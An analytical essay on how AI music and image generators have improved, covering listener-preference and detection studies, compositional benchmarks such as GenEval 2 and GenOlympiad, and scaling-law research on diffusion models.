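Alibaba's Qwen-Music did slightly better against Suno V5.5 in the company's own test than on the Artificial Analysis board. In Alibaba's test, which used professional listeners, it was level with Suno, with 50.3% of votes. On the board, where it was entered as JazzCat, it was 54 points behind, which corresponds to 42% of votes.

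Suno v6, released in September 2026, leads a newer board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, with a score of 1,144. The faster v6-mini is next with 1,132, then Mureka V9.5 with 1,102. Google's Lyria 3.5 has 1,051. Suno's V5.5 isn't on this board, but it can be compared with v6 through four other models that are on both the older and newer boards. V5.5 led those four by an average of 98 points on the older board, and v6 leads them by 135 on the newer one. This suggests a gain of nearly 40 points in six months, enough for v6 to win 55% of votes against V5.5, though estimates based on each of the four models alone range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 78.

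The YuE2 team's expert votes allow a longer comparison, because the experts judged several Suno versions against the same YuE2 songs. For each request, YuE2 generated eight songs and the best was chosen automatically. The table also gives each Suno version's average SongBench score.

| Suno version | Experts preferred Suno | Experts preferred YuE2 | Suno's SongBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.5 (May 2025) | 30.5% | 57.3% | 6.70 |
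| v5 (September 2025) | 39.9% | 40.4% | 6.87 |
| v6 (September 2026) | 59.3% | 31.6% | 6.56 |

If ties count as half a vote for each side, these figures put v6 about 195 Elo points above v4.5, so people would choose the newer version about three times in four. That is a large gain for 16 months, with no sign of a plateau. The experts also heard a clear improvement between v4.5 and v5 that hardly appears on the other board. Part of the reason may be that about half of the YuE2 team's requests were in Chinese.

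SongBench gives v6 the lowest score of the three, although the experts liked it best. Someone relying on the automatic score would have concluded that progress had stopped or even reversed, as with GenEval and the newer image models. Claims about progress may be hard to check later, because Shulman says Suno will retire its previous models, after which nobody will be able to prompt them.

### Can listeners tell?

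People can prefer a generated song and still recognise it as generated, so recognition needs separate tests. The most careful one is *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier experiments used music that the researchers had generated themselves. *Echoes of Humanity* instead used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, and paired them with Jamendo tracks from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed.

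The experiment was a randomised crossover trial, meaning every participant heard both kinds of pair, in random order. For random pairs, the computer combined any of five Suno songs with any of five human ones, so a metal song could appear beside a pop song. For similar pairs, the researchers chose ten pairs within the same genre whose CLAP embeddings were very close. Each person heard two pairs of each kind, then an attention check that paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a generated song whose first line says that it is not human.

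Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven, answered that pair correctly and knew none of the other songs. Participants could name either song as the generated one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". When they named one song, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% on similar pairs. On similar pairs with lyrics, the figure was 75%.

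These percentages count only the 57% of answers in which people named a single song. Every pair contained exactly one generated song, so the other answers were all wrong or undecided. Counting every answer, people were right 34% of the time.

Similar songs may have been easier to tell apart because listeners can directly compare the voices and recordings of two songs in the same style. A pop song and a metal song differ in so many ways that a slightly artificial voice is easy to miss. The particular songs used may also explain some of the difference, because there were only ten similar pairs. In the researchers' main statistical model, which allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity was less certain (p = 0.10).

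Participants could also explain their answers, and they mostly mentioned the voice and the lyrics. The researchers' most common labels for these comments included "artificial", "generic" and "robotic". One participant heard a singer who never seemed to breathe, and another noticed a noise at the end of each word. People who answered correctly referred more often to the voice, the sound and technical features of the recording than those who answered incorrectly, but the researchers did not find that the lyrics helped. Participants who already knew about AI music did better, as did people who had played an instrument for more than ten years.

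All these songs predate Suno v4.5, so songs from the newest models may well be harder to recognise as AI-generated. The generator also matters. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who didn't know who had composed the music rated how human the songs seemed, giving Suno's an average of 3.64 and Stable Audio's 2.88.

A much more famous result comes from an October 2025 survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries by the polling company Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that 97% of listeners "cannot distinguish" generated music from human music, which is a considerably stronger claim than the survey can support.

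Participants in Deezer (2025) heard three tracks, two generated and one real, and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer reports that 97% "failed" but doesn't define a pass. Passing presumably required all three answers to be correct. By that standard, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, and someone who judged each track correctly 70% of the time would still fail about two times in three.

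The pass rate of 3% is well below the 12.5% expected from coin tosses. Random guessing can't easily explain that, but a tendency to assume that music is human-made can. If people called each track human 80% of the time, regardless of who or what made it, they would identify both AI tracks and the human one correctly 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% of the time. The survey result is therefore consistent with people hearing no difference and usually assuming that a person had made the music. It doesn't show how often they were right about a single track.

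Press reports describe the task in different ways. According to Ross (2025), in *97% of people “can’t tell the difference” between AI and human-made music*, participants had to identify which of three tracks were generated. If they had known that exactly one was real, a random guess would have been right one time in three. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that the clips were rock music and that the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. If everybody heard the same clips, the 97% figure is based on just three pieces of music, and the human one may not have sounded much like a modern song. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its own system for detecting and labelling generated tracks.

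### Long structure and fine control

The maximum length of a generated song has grown quickly. ACE-Step 1.5, an open-weight model from 2026, can generate ten minutes of music. But long songs may still lack coherence. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that no accepted measure can distinguish a coherent three-minute song from one that only sounds plausible from moment to moment. SongBench includes a score for structure that agrees fairly well with experts' ratings, but its overall scores ranked Suno's versions in the wrong order.

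An example from the YuE2 team gives an idea of what listeners miss. Given the same lyrics, the version with a written score varied a four-note pattern in the verse and brought it back an octave higher in the chorus. The version without one repeated the same four notes four times, and its chorus was less related to the verse. The team picked this example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Planning also creates a difficulty, because the part of the model that produces the sound usually trains on correct plans taken from real songs, but in use it has to work from the model's own plans, including their mistakes.

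Control over details is also hard to judge. Shulman says that v6 can have a gospel choir sing a chorus or change one word of a lyric without changing the rest of the song, but his announcement has no figures for how often this works. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) states that its tests do not directly measure whether the model follows individual notes, chords or bars. Simple checks can be misleading. A model that writes nearly everything with four beats to the bar will seem to follow a request for four beats, so a fair test has to include a request for three and check whether the music changes.

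With YuE2, a musician can correct notes in the score, but the model then performs the whole song again, so a producer can't change one note and keep the rest of the recording. The team found that these corrections changed the melody and chords as intended and largely preserved the rest of the composition. A more basic problem for musicians outside the mainstream is that, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, song models concentrate on English and Mandarin pop, and most of the world's musical traditions are under-represented in the training data.

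## Which failures have been overcome, and which remain?

Votes and average scores show that pictures and songs have improved, but not which mistakes have disappeared. For pictures, this can be checked because critics listed the models' mistakes in 2022. The best-known complaints were garbled lettering, hands with too many fingers, the wrong number of objects, and confusion about who does what to whom. Newer models make most of these mistakes much less often, though the evidence on hands is mixed. They still fail most prompts that combine many requirements.

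### The complaints of 2022

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reports results for fourteen prompts designed to expose suspected weaknesses in the model, with ten pictures for each prompt. Five prompts produced at least one completely correct picture, but no prompt produced ten.

"A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2" called the visual quality "stunning" and found that the model almost always included two or three requested objects. The model had much more trouble with the relations between them. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. Only one picture of a pear cut into seven pieces had seven pieces. Half of the oil paintings of a couple caught in the rain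 without umbrellas included an umbrella. The lettering in a baseball scene was gibberish, and no picture of an old man talking to his parents showed him with two older people.

Marcus and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model was particularly bad at compositionality, or building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. They also noted that the right standard depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, but a system people trust with their safety has to be right nearly every time.

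These prompts were few and hand-picked. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) reports a larger test of DALL-E 2. Its 75 short prompts combined 15 basic relations with objects and characters drawn at random from a list of 12, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana. Some relations were physical, such as "in" and "under", and others involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". Conwell and Ullman collected 18 pictures for each prompt and asked 169 participants which ones matched it. On average, participants accepted only 22% of the pictures, with 17% for physical relations and 28% for those with an agent.

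Conwell and Ullman's argument relied more on differences within a single relation than on the average. Participants accepted 87% of DALL-E 2's pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The model could easily draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. Someone who understands "on" can apply it to any two objects, so Conwell and Ullman attributed the successes to the many training pictures of spoons in cups. They concluded that DALL-E 2 did not yet have compositionality for relations, and suspected that what it had learned differed in kind from what even infants know.

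That last step goes beyond the data. A model could have learned something about "on" and still draw the spoon in the cup because it has seen that arrangement so often. If so, models should gradually get better at depicting relations, with unusual pairs lagging behind familiar ones. If models could only copy familiar scenes, they should hardly improve on unusual pairs at all.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They reworded 25 of the prompts, mainly to get them past the content filter. The newer model did better on all the relations. For "in", "on" and "near", agreement between prompt and picture rose from below 40% to above 80%. When the researchers swapped the roles in 30 of the prompts, so that a rabbit chased a tiger, for example, the model did significantly worse. It also did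 badly on most combinations of two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the swapped prompts failed because such scenes are rare in the training data, but their own check only weakly supports this. They used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was as English text. The correlation between this estimate and how well the image matched the prompt was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They also had DALL-E 3 use the exact prompts, which ChatGPT normally rewrote, so ordinary users may well have had better results.

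### The same faults in newer models

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues built to replace the saturated GenEval test, provides more recent evidence on relations and counting. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects with 18 attributes (colours, patterns and materials), numbers from two to seven, six positions and three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over"). The combinations are random, so a prompt may ask for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. People checked each element of a picture separately. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of elements each got right.

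| Type of element | SD 2.1 (2022) | SD 3.5-large (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 55.1 | 91.6 | 99.0 |
| Attribute | 30.4 | 70.3 | 91.4 |
| Number | 22.3 | 52.2 | 70.1 |
| Position | 11.7 | 39.5 | 70.2 |
| Verb | 17.8 | 55.6 | 86.7 |

The verbs most directly test the old complaint about who does what to whom, and the success rate on them rose from 18% to 87% in less than three years. Since the animals were paired at random, this is hard to explain if models can only reproduce familiar scenes. However, the sample was probably only 45 verbs, since every model's verb score is a multiple of 1/45. "Playing with" is also easier than the other two verbs, because it doesn't matter which animal is which.

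Models have also become much better at counting and positioning objects, but even the best in this test got about three in ten requests wrong. These are ordinary requests, such as five candles or a guitar behind a suitcase, so basic abilities still had plenty of room to improve at the end of 2025.

Lettering has probably improved most. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which tested many models on the same prompts, gives DALL-E 3 a score of 24 out of 100 for text and GPT-4o's image generator 89. The score for negation, the problem behind the unwanted umbrellas, rose from 59 to 90 between the same two models. *UniGenBench++* (2025), which uses long prompts, gives Nano Banana Pro 96 for text, although the judge was another Google model. Longer passages used to be much harder than a word or two on a sign. On a test of long texts reported in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), GPT Image 1 scored 0.956 out of 1 in English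 and Qwen-Image 0.943, while the open-weight model Janus Pro scored 0.019. Good lettering in English doesn't guarantee it in other scripts, since GPT Image 1 scored only 0.619 in Chinese.

Whether image models have overcome their trouble with hands depends heavily on how strict the judge is. GPT-4o scored 88 in *Pref-GRPO* on prompts that ask for an action with the hands, up from 61 for DALL-E 3, but a hand can hold a cup as requested and still have six fingers. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) had people paint over the visible flaws in pictures by four recent models, and all four came close to a perfect score. Yet in the tests by Li and colleagues, the best model averaged only 20.9 for anatomical fidelity. Their scale gives 0 for a failure, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work, so at least 65% of that model's pictures failed.

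These results are compatible. An extra finger takes up little of a picture, so it hardly affects a score based on the painted area, but a strict judge can fail the whole picture for it. Anatomy also covers much more than hands.

The prompt about the old man and his parents tested common sense, because it never said how old the parents should look. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) separates prompts that describe everything in the picture from prompts that leave something to infer. Qwen-Image scored 78.0 on the first kind but only 49.3 on the second. Nano Banana Pro, which reasons about a request before drawing, scored 89.7 and 82.7. The weakness Marcus and colleagues pointed out is still obvious in some models, but the strongest have largely closed the gap, at least on this test.

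### Small errors add up in long prompts

Image models still fail most prompts in the GenEval 2 benchmark. Kamath and colleagues used 100 prompts of each length from 3 to 10 elements. "Three pink pigs" has three elements: the number, the colour and the animal. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of single elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, because a prompt counts as failed if any element is wrong.

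That gap is about what one would expect from simple arithmetic. If every element has the same chance $p$ of being right, and mistakes are independent, a prompt with $k$ elements comes out right with probability $p^k$. For $p=0.853$, this is 62% with three elements and 20% with ten. The average over all eight lengths is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=3}^{10}0.853^{\,k}\approx 0.38$$

which is close to the actual 35.8%. The low score for whole prompts therefore doesn't require some separate inability to combine things. A model that is wrong about one element in seven will fail most long prompts.

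Modest improvements on single elements could also greatly increase the share of whole prompts that models get right. If they got 95% of elements right, the same formula gives 72% of whole prompts, double the current figure. Getting 90% of whole prompts right would take about 98.4% of elements. Someone who looked only at whole prompts might see a sudden leap in ability when accuracy on single elements had risen steadily.

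The formula overestimates how well models do on the longest prompts, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, without rewriting, got 84.4% of elements right, so it should have got about 60% of three-element prompts and 18% of ten-element prompts right. It got 58% and 4%. Long prompts contain more of the difficult elements, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. A ten-element prompt in GenEval 2 includes three objects, at least two numbers, at least two attributes and at least one position or verb. Gemini's average success rate for each type implies that it should have got at least 14% of these prompts right. There were apparently only 50 pictures at each length, so chance could play a part, but crowding a scene probably makes every element harder to get right. In that case, 95% accuracy on single elements would give less than 72% on whole prompts, unless models also got better at crowded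 scenes.

Kamath and colleagues tested no models from 2026. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports a much higher score for a system that plans a picture, checks the result, makes corrections and submits the best version. The system scores 84.3 on GenEval 2's automatic measure for whole prompts, compared with 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. An automatic judge estimates the probability that each element of a picture is right, and the picture's score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so 84.3 does not mean that 84.3% of prompts were correct. If the judge gives nine elements a 99% chance of being right and the tenth a 10% chance, the picture still scores 79, although a person would almost certainly reject it.

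The system also seems to choose its pictures with the same judge that later grades them, since its own scores and the official ones are almost identical. It may therefore have selected some pictures that the judge rates highly but a person would not. Checking and correcting probably help a good deal, but comparing 84.3 with the 35.8% from human judges doesn't show that the test is nearly solved.

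### GenOlympiad

In October 2026, Hu, Bell and Zheng published *GenOlympiad*, a harder test designed to find where the best image models still fail. They wrote example prompts by hand, had Claude Opus 5 propose about 1,600 more tasks, and kept 801 after checking quality and difficulty. One prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A third asks for the captain of the last-placed football team celebrating, and the model must work out which team that is from the printed results.

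Grading such pictures is difficult because a vision model often miscounts 23 dice too. Hu and colleagues therefore split the job into small steps. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and a picture that fails any of these gets zero. Software then draws a box around each die, and the judge checks the boxes and reads the numbers. An ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For the compass, the software extends the needle into a line and checks whether it meets the outline of the sun. If the boxes or lines still don't fit after several attempts, the researchers leave the task out of that model's score.

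This makes the grading much more reliable. On 117 questions that needed such boxes or lines, adding them raised the judge's agreement with people from 68% to 91%. Agreement was 95% across all 365 questions that people checked. GPT-5.6 agreed with Gemini on nearly 97% of the questions, so bias towards Google's image models is unlikely to matter much.

The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which everything is right. Nano Banana Pro scored highest of the image models, at 23.9%, followed by Seedream 5.0 Pro at 15.1% and GPT-Image-2.5 at 14.9%. The table gives strict scores for each of the nine kinds of task. The last two columns involve language models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 draws it, and in the other, GPT-6 Astra draws the picture by writing code.

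| Kind of task | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-2.5 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewriting | GPT-6 Astra, by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11.4 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 7.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 10.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | 5.1 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
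| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 1.3 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Latent computation | 2.9 | 6.5 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Consistency across the picture | 2.6 | 9.8 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Overall | 5.2 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Latent computation means that the prompt gives a problem whose answer has to appear in the picture, as with the dice.

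OpenAI's scores rose with every release, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0 for version 1.5, 10.2 for version 2 and 14.9 for version 2.5. The steps are not quite comparable, because Hu and colleagues used versions 1.5 and 2, along with three other models, to filter out easy tasks. That lowered those two versions' scores and could make the last step look too large. Comparing GPT-Image-1 with version 2.5 is fairer, because neither was used in the filter. The score nearly tripled between them in about a year and a half, which looks more like continued progress than a plateau.

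The filter may also inflate the score of Nano Banana Pro, which was not part of it either. Google's newer Nano Banana 2 was part of the filter and scored only 12.4, so the difference between the two does not prove that Google's models have become worse.

Open-weight models show hardly any progress on this test. FLUX.1 dev, from 2024, and FLUX.2 dev, from late 2025, both score 3.5. On the relaxed score, which gives credit for partly correct pictures, the newer model scores slightly higher, 10.3 against 7.7. The test is too hard to compare models at this level. Qwen-Image, the best model in GenEval 2, scores 2.2. Some prompts are also too long for open-weight models' text encoders, and the grader leaves out more tasks for weaker models because it can't identify what they have drawn.

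World knowledge seems to be improving slowly, though the evidence for this is weak. The four OpenAI models scored 3.9, 2.9, 5.4 and 6.8 on tasks involving facts such as national flags and the time difference between two countries. Some of these tasks need live information, such as today's air quality, which a model without web search can get right only by luck. Scores for single kinds of task are also rather unstable. When the researchers ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall score hardly changed, going from 14.9 to 14.2, but its world knowledge score rose from 6.8 to 11.5, which would make progress look much faster.

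### Working out the answer and drawing it

Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raises GPT-Image-2.5's overall score from 14.9 to 33.0, and its score for latent computation from 6.5 to 55.8, without any change to the image model. With the dice, for instance, the language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131, and the image model then only has to draw them. PromptEnhancer, a smaller model built specifically to rewrite image prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1, so rewriting a prompt in more detail is not enough by itself.

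Hu and colleagues had tried to avoid this kind of shortcut by telling Claude not to propose tasks in which a language model could compute the result and describe the finished picture in simple words. The large gain shows that many such tasks remained. ChatGPT can do some of this reasoning itself, so its users may get better results than the score of 14.9 suggests.

For spatial reasoning, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with rewriting. The drop may be chance, since the relaxed score barely moved, from 34.6 to 34.3, and the second run without rewriting had a strict score of 16.5. It's safer to say that rewriting doesn't help with spatial tasks than that it does harm. A correct three-point perspective is hard to put into words, so a language model has little to pass on.

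GPT-6 Astra writes a web page with code that draws the picture from shapes, instead of using an image model. Code that draws a candy 37 times will produce exactly 37 candies. Astra scored 40.5, far above any image model. Its pictures are less attractive, with an automatic rating of 4.6 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5. Astra could also search the web, which probably helped with world knowledge.

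GPT-5.6 Sol was tested both ways. It scored 37.5 overall when it drew by writing code, and 33.0 when it only rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. On latent computation, rewriting scored slightly higher than code, 55.8 to 53.3, so the image model can often draw the answer once a language model has worked it out. On spatial tasks, rewriting scored 12.5 and code 28.2, so the image model itself seems to be a large part of the problem there.

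These results weaken one version of the ceiling view, that current methods cannot handle requests that need reasoning. Many of the failures disappear when an existing language model does the reasoning first. But even Astra fails about six tasks in ten. No system scored above 29 on spatial reasoning or on physical consistency, which includes gravity, mirrors and water jets. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best score for physical logic was 31.9. Better planning alone will probably not be enough for such scenes.

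### How much the choice of prompts matters

Hu and colleagues started from examples that GPT-Image-2 got wrong, then kept a task only if at most two of the five models in their filter got full marks and the average score was low. Models like those in the filter will score low on any test built this way, however good they are at everything else. Nano Banana Pro's score of 23.9 therefore doesn't mean that it fails three out of four requests from its users.

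Such a test leaves out what models can already do. The researchers' notes for Claude list some of the prompts they threw out as examples of tasks that are too easy. For one of them, GPT-Image-2 correctly drew a still life with eight objects and eight relations between them, including an orange bottle behind a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. In 2022, DALL-E 2 had failed in all ten attempts at an image with a ball, a pyramid, a car and a toaster. GPT-Image-2 also drew a row of objects beside a mirror, correctly reversing their order and the writing on a label in the reflection, and worked out how far three connected gears would turn.

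Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, chose difficult prompts differently. They took about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs, had a language model rate how hard each would be to draw, and tested four image models on 48 of those with the highest rating. They did not filter out prompts on which models had succeeded. On a scale that gave credit for partly correct pictures, Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Each model's pictures missed an average of only half a requirement.

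The two leading models mostly lost points for wrong counts, garbled text and impossible shapes, all familiar mistakes from 2022. One prompt asked for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at a swimming pool. Only FLUX.2 got the numbers right, but it made a mistake with the officials' hands.

The high scores deserve some caution too. Abdoli and colleagues work for a data company, Perle, and didn't check the grades against human judgement. A Google model graded all the pictures, including Google's own. Partial credit also doesn't show how many pictures were completely right. In GenEval 2, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of elements right, but only 35.8% of prompts right in full. Since the descriptions come from real photographs, they contain few scenes as strange as a losing captain celebrating.

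The difficulty of a test is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is. A hard test is more useful for measuring change, provided that the prompts stay the same and the models being compared were not used to choose them. Even then, a low score may not last. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,000 drawing tasks in the style of school and university exams, covering ten subjects, and described them as a great challenge for the 17 models tested. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-Image-2, released in April 2026, has a strict score of 74.6% on that test. They also report that Nano Banana Pro passes 53.7% of the tasks in MathGen, a 2026 test of mathematical drawings such as angles and graphs of functions. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2 scores 10.2.

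## Does more computing power still buy better models?

Some of the improvement since 2022 presumably came from larger training runs, but OpenAI and Google don't publish how much computing power they used to train their image models. Other researchers have trained series of smaller models with increasing amounts of computing power to measure how fast the training loss falls. Six such studies from 2020 to 2026 all found that more computing power lowers the loss, and that a simple formula describes by how much. The studies don't establish how long this can continue or how much a lower loss improves the pictures.

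### The terms of a scaling law

The formula has two parts, one that shrinks with computing and one that doesn't:

$$L(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}+\beta$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the number of FLOPs spent on training. The last term, $\beta$, is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. The first term is the reducible loss, where $A$ sets its overall size and $\alpha$ determines how fast it shrinks as $C$ grows.

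Chickering and colleagues fitted this formula to the ABRA models in several ways. One fit gives $A$ = 1.37, $\alpha$ = 0.0371 and $\beta$ = 0.3874. At their largest budget of 10²² FLOPs, the reducible loss $AC^{-\alpha}$ is 1.37 × 0.1527 = 0.2092, and adding $\beta$ gives a total of 0.5966. With ten times the budget, the reducible loss would fall to 0.1921 and the total to 0.5795.

Increasing computing power tenfold removes about 8% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 8% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss would take about 130 million times the computing power. Returns diminish this way from the first run, so the growing amount of computing needed for each gain doesn't by itself mean that a ceiling is near. A run that ended well above the predicted loss would be much better evidence of a ceiling.

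The loss has a floor because even a perfect network can't work out everything it has to predict from its input, a mixture of picture and noise. When the input contains almost no noise, the picture is clear but the noise can't be recovered. The best prediction for the noise is then its average, zero, which gives a squared error of about 1 whatever the network's size. When the input is almost pure noise, the network has to guess the picture in the same way. Chickering and colleagues found that the loss was close to its minimum at both extremes, and that most of the reducible loss came from the mixtures in between. When they divided the range of mixtures into ten parts, the loss in each part followed its own power law, some much steeper than others.

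These small differences are hard to measure. While one ABRA model was training, the random variation between batches of pictures was four to seven times as large as the improvement over 10,000 steps. The researchers therefore used a running average of the network's parameters and tested it on 100,000 pictures from a separate collection.

### A larger network or more pictures

A given amount of computing power can train a large network on few pictures or a small one on many. For language models, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chickering and colleagues found that image models do best with about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times as many. Most of their alternative estimates fell between 183 and 202.

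A likely reason is that one small patch of a picture gives the network less information than one word does. When the researchers raised the resolution from 256 to 768 pixels a side, which spreads the same scene over more patches, the best ratio rose from about 165 to about 247.

In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) concluded that the network should grow faster than the data as the computing budget increases. They trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on budgets of 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. For each budget, they plotted the loss against model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. With ten times the budget, their formula makes the network 3.7 times as large and the data 2.7 times, while in the ABRA study both grow by a factor of about 3.2.

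*Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Adobe, also supports an even split for images. Researchers have reached other answers for video and for older kinds of image model, as the table shows. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, covers models that predicted tiny pictures token by token. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mainly covers short video clips. If the best model size grows with computing power $C$ as $C^a$, an exponent $a$ of 0.5 means an even split, and a higher one favours larger networks.

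| Study | Type of model | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | Autoregressive, images | 0.64–0.75 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | Diffusion, images | 0.57 |
| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Diffusion, video | 0.41–0.43 |
| Chickering and colleagues, 2026 | Diffusion, images | 0.50 |
| Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Diffusion, images | 0.48–0.52 |
| Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Diffusion, video | 0.53–0.56 |

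Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training settings. Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, for every model size. Yin and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 for video with fixed settings, but it fell to 0.41 when they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run. Both 2026 studies used a rule to adjust the learning rate as the networks grew. Tuning can't explain all of the disagreement, because Chimera's exponent for video is well above 0.41.

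The split between network size and training data matters less to the question of a ceiling than one might expect. At a fixed budget, an ABRA model trained on twice the ideal number of tokens per parameter has a loss less than 0.5% higher than the best possible. Training a network that is too large on too few pictures raises the loss much more. A developer who isn't sure of the right split can therefore choose a smaller network with very little increase in loss.

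Chickering and colleagues found another regularity in the training curves. They subtracted the estimated floor from each model's loss, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. After the first 15% of training, the curves of different-sized models differed no more than those of repeated runs of the same model. They call this scaling collapse, and developers could use it to notice early that an expensive run is going wrong. The comparison with repeated runs covers only models of up to 250 million parameters, so the pattern might not hold at larger sizes.

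### Lower loss and better pictures

A falling loss matters little unless the images improve too. Researchers usually check this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet audio distance. FID uses embeddings from a network trained on photographs, and a lower score is again better.

Liang and colleagues fitted one formula to the loss and another to FID:

$$L=2.3943\,C^{-0.0273},\qquad \text{FID}=2.2566\times10^{6}\,C^{-0.234}$$

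They then trained a model of about 1 billion parameters with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times the largest budget used for the fit, and both predictions were very close. Between those two budgets, the formulas predict that the loss falls by 14%, from 0.735 to 0.632, while FID falls by 73%, from 91 to 25. A modest change in the loss can therefore accompany a large change in the pictures. Scores on GenEval and scores from networks trained to predict people's preferences also rose steadily with the budget.

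Chickering and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger computing budgets and four common measures: FID, KID, CMMD and CLIPScore. KID compares the same embeddings as FID with a different statistic, and CMMD makes a similar comparison using embeddings from CLIP. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well each picture matches its prompt. All four measures improved as a power law with more computing power, but they imply different ways to allocate it.

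| Measure | Best image tokens per parameter | Change in this ratio with 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | about 200 | hardly any |
| FID | 182 | up about 75% |
| KID | 257 | up about 75% |
| CLIPScore | 153 | down about 20% |
| CMMD | 294 | down about 50% |

Optimizing for FID means putting a growing share of the computing budget into data, while optimizing for CMMD means putting it into a larger network. Nobody has established which choice produces pictures that people prefer. Every measure still improved as the budget grew, so the disagreement affects how fast quality improves more than whether it improves.

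None of these measures tests difficult requests, where the evidence is less encouraging. FLUX.2 [dev] did no better than FLUX.1 [dev] on GenOlympiad's strict measure, even though it has 32 billion parameters and the older model has 12 billion. The developer hasn't said how much computing either model took, but the much larger network didn't solve these tasks.

### How close is the floor?

Yin and colleagues provide the most striking numbers for the ceiling view. They applied their video method to single frames, which made it an image model, and estimated that its loss could not fall below 0.6183. A model with 1.07 billion parameters then reached 0.6340. If that estimate is right, more computing or data could reduce the loss by at most another 0.0157, or 2.5%, with the same method.

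But the run used only 2 billion tokens, about two per parameter, and roughly 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which a single modern GPU could do in less than half a day. Image models trained with thousands of times as much computing make far better pictures than models trained with so little. So either the real floor is lower than 0.6183, or the last 2.5% of the loss accounts for most of the quality people care about. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that image quality was near its limit.

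There are also good reasons to doubt the estimate. The model did better than the loss of 0.6414 that Yin and colleagues' formula had predicted. The error was 1.2% of the loss, which they describe as small, but almost a third of the predicted distance from the floor, which was 0.0231. The formula is therefore too inaccurate near the floor to locate it exactly. The video fit was more accurate, with errors of 0.03% and 0.15% in two tests, and it put the floor at 0.4856.

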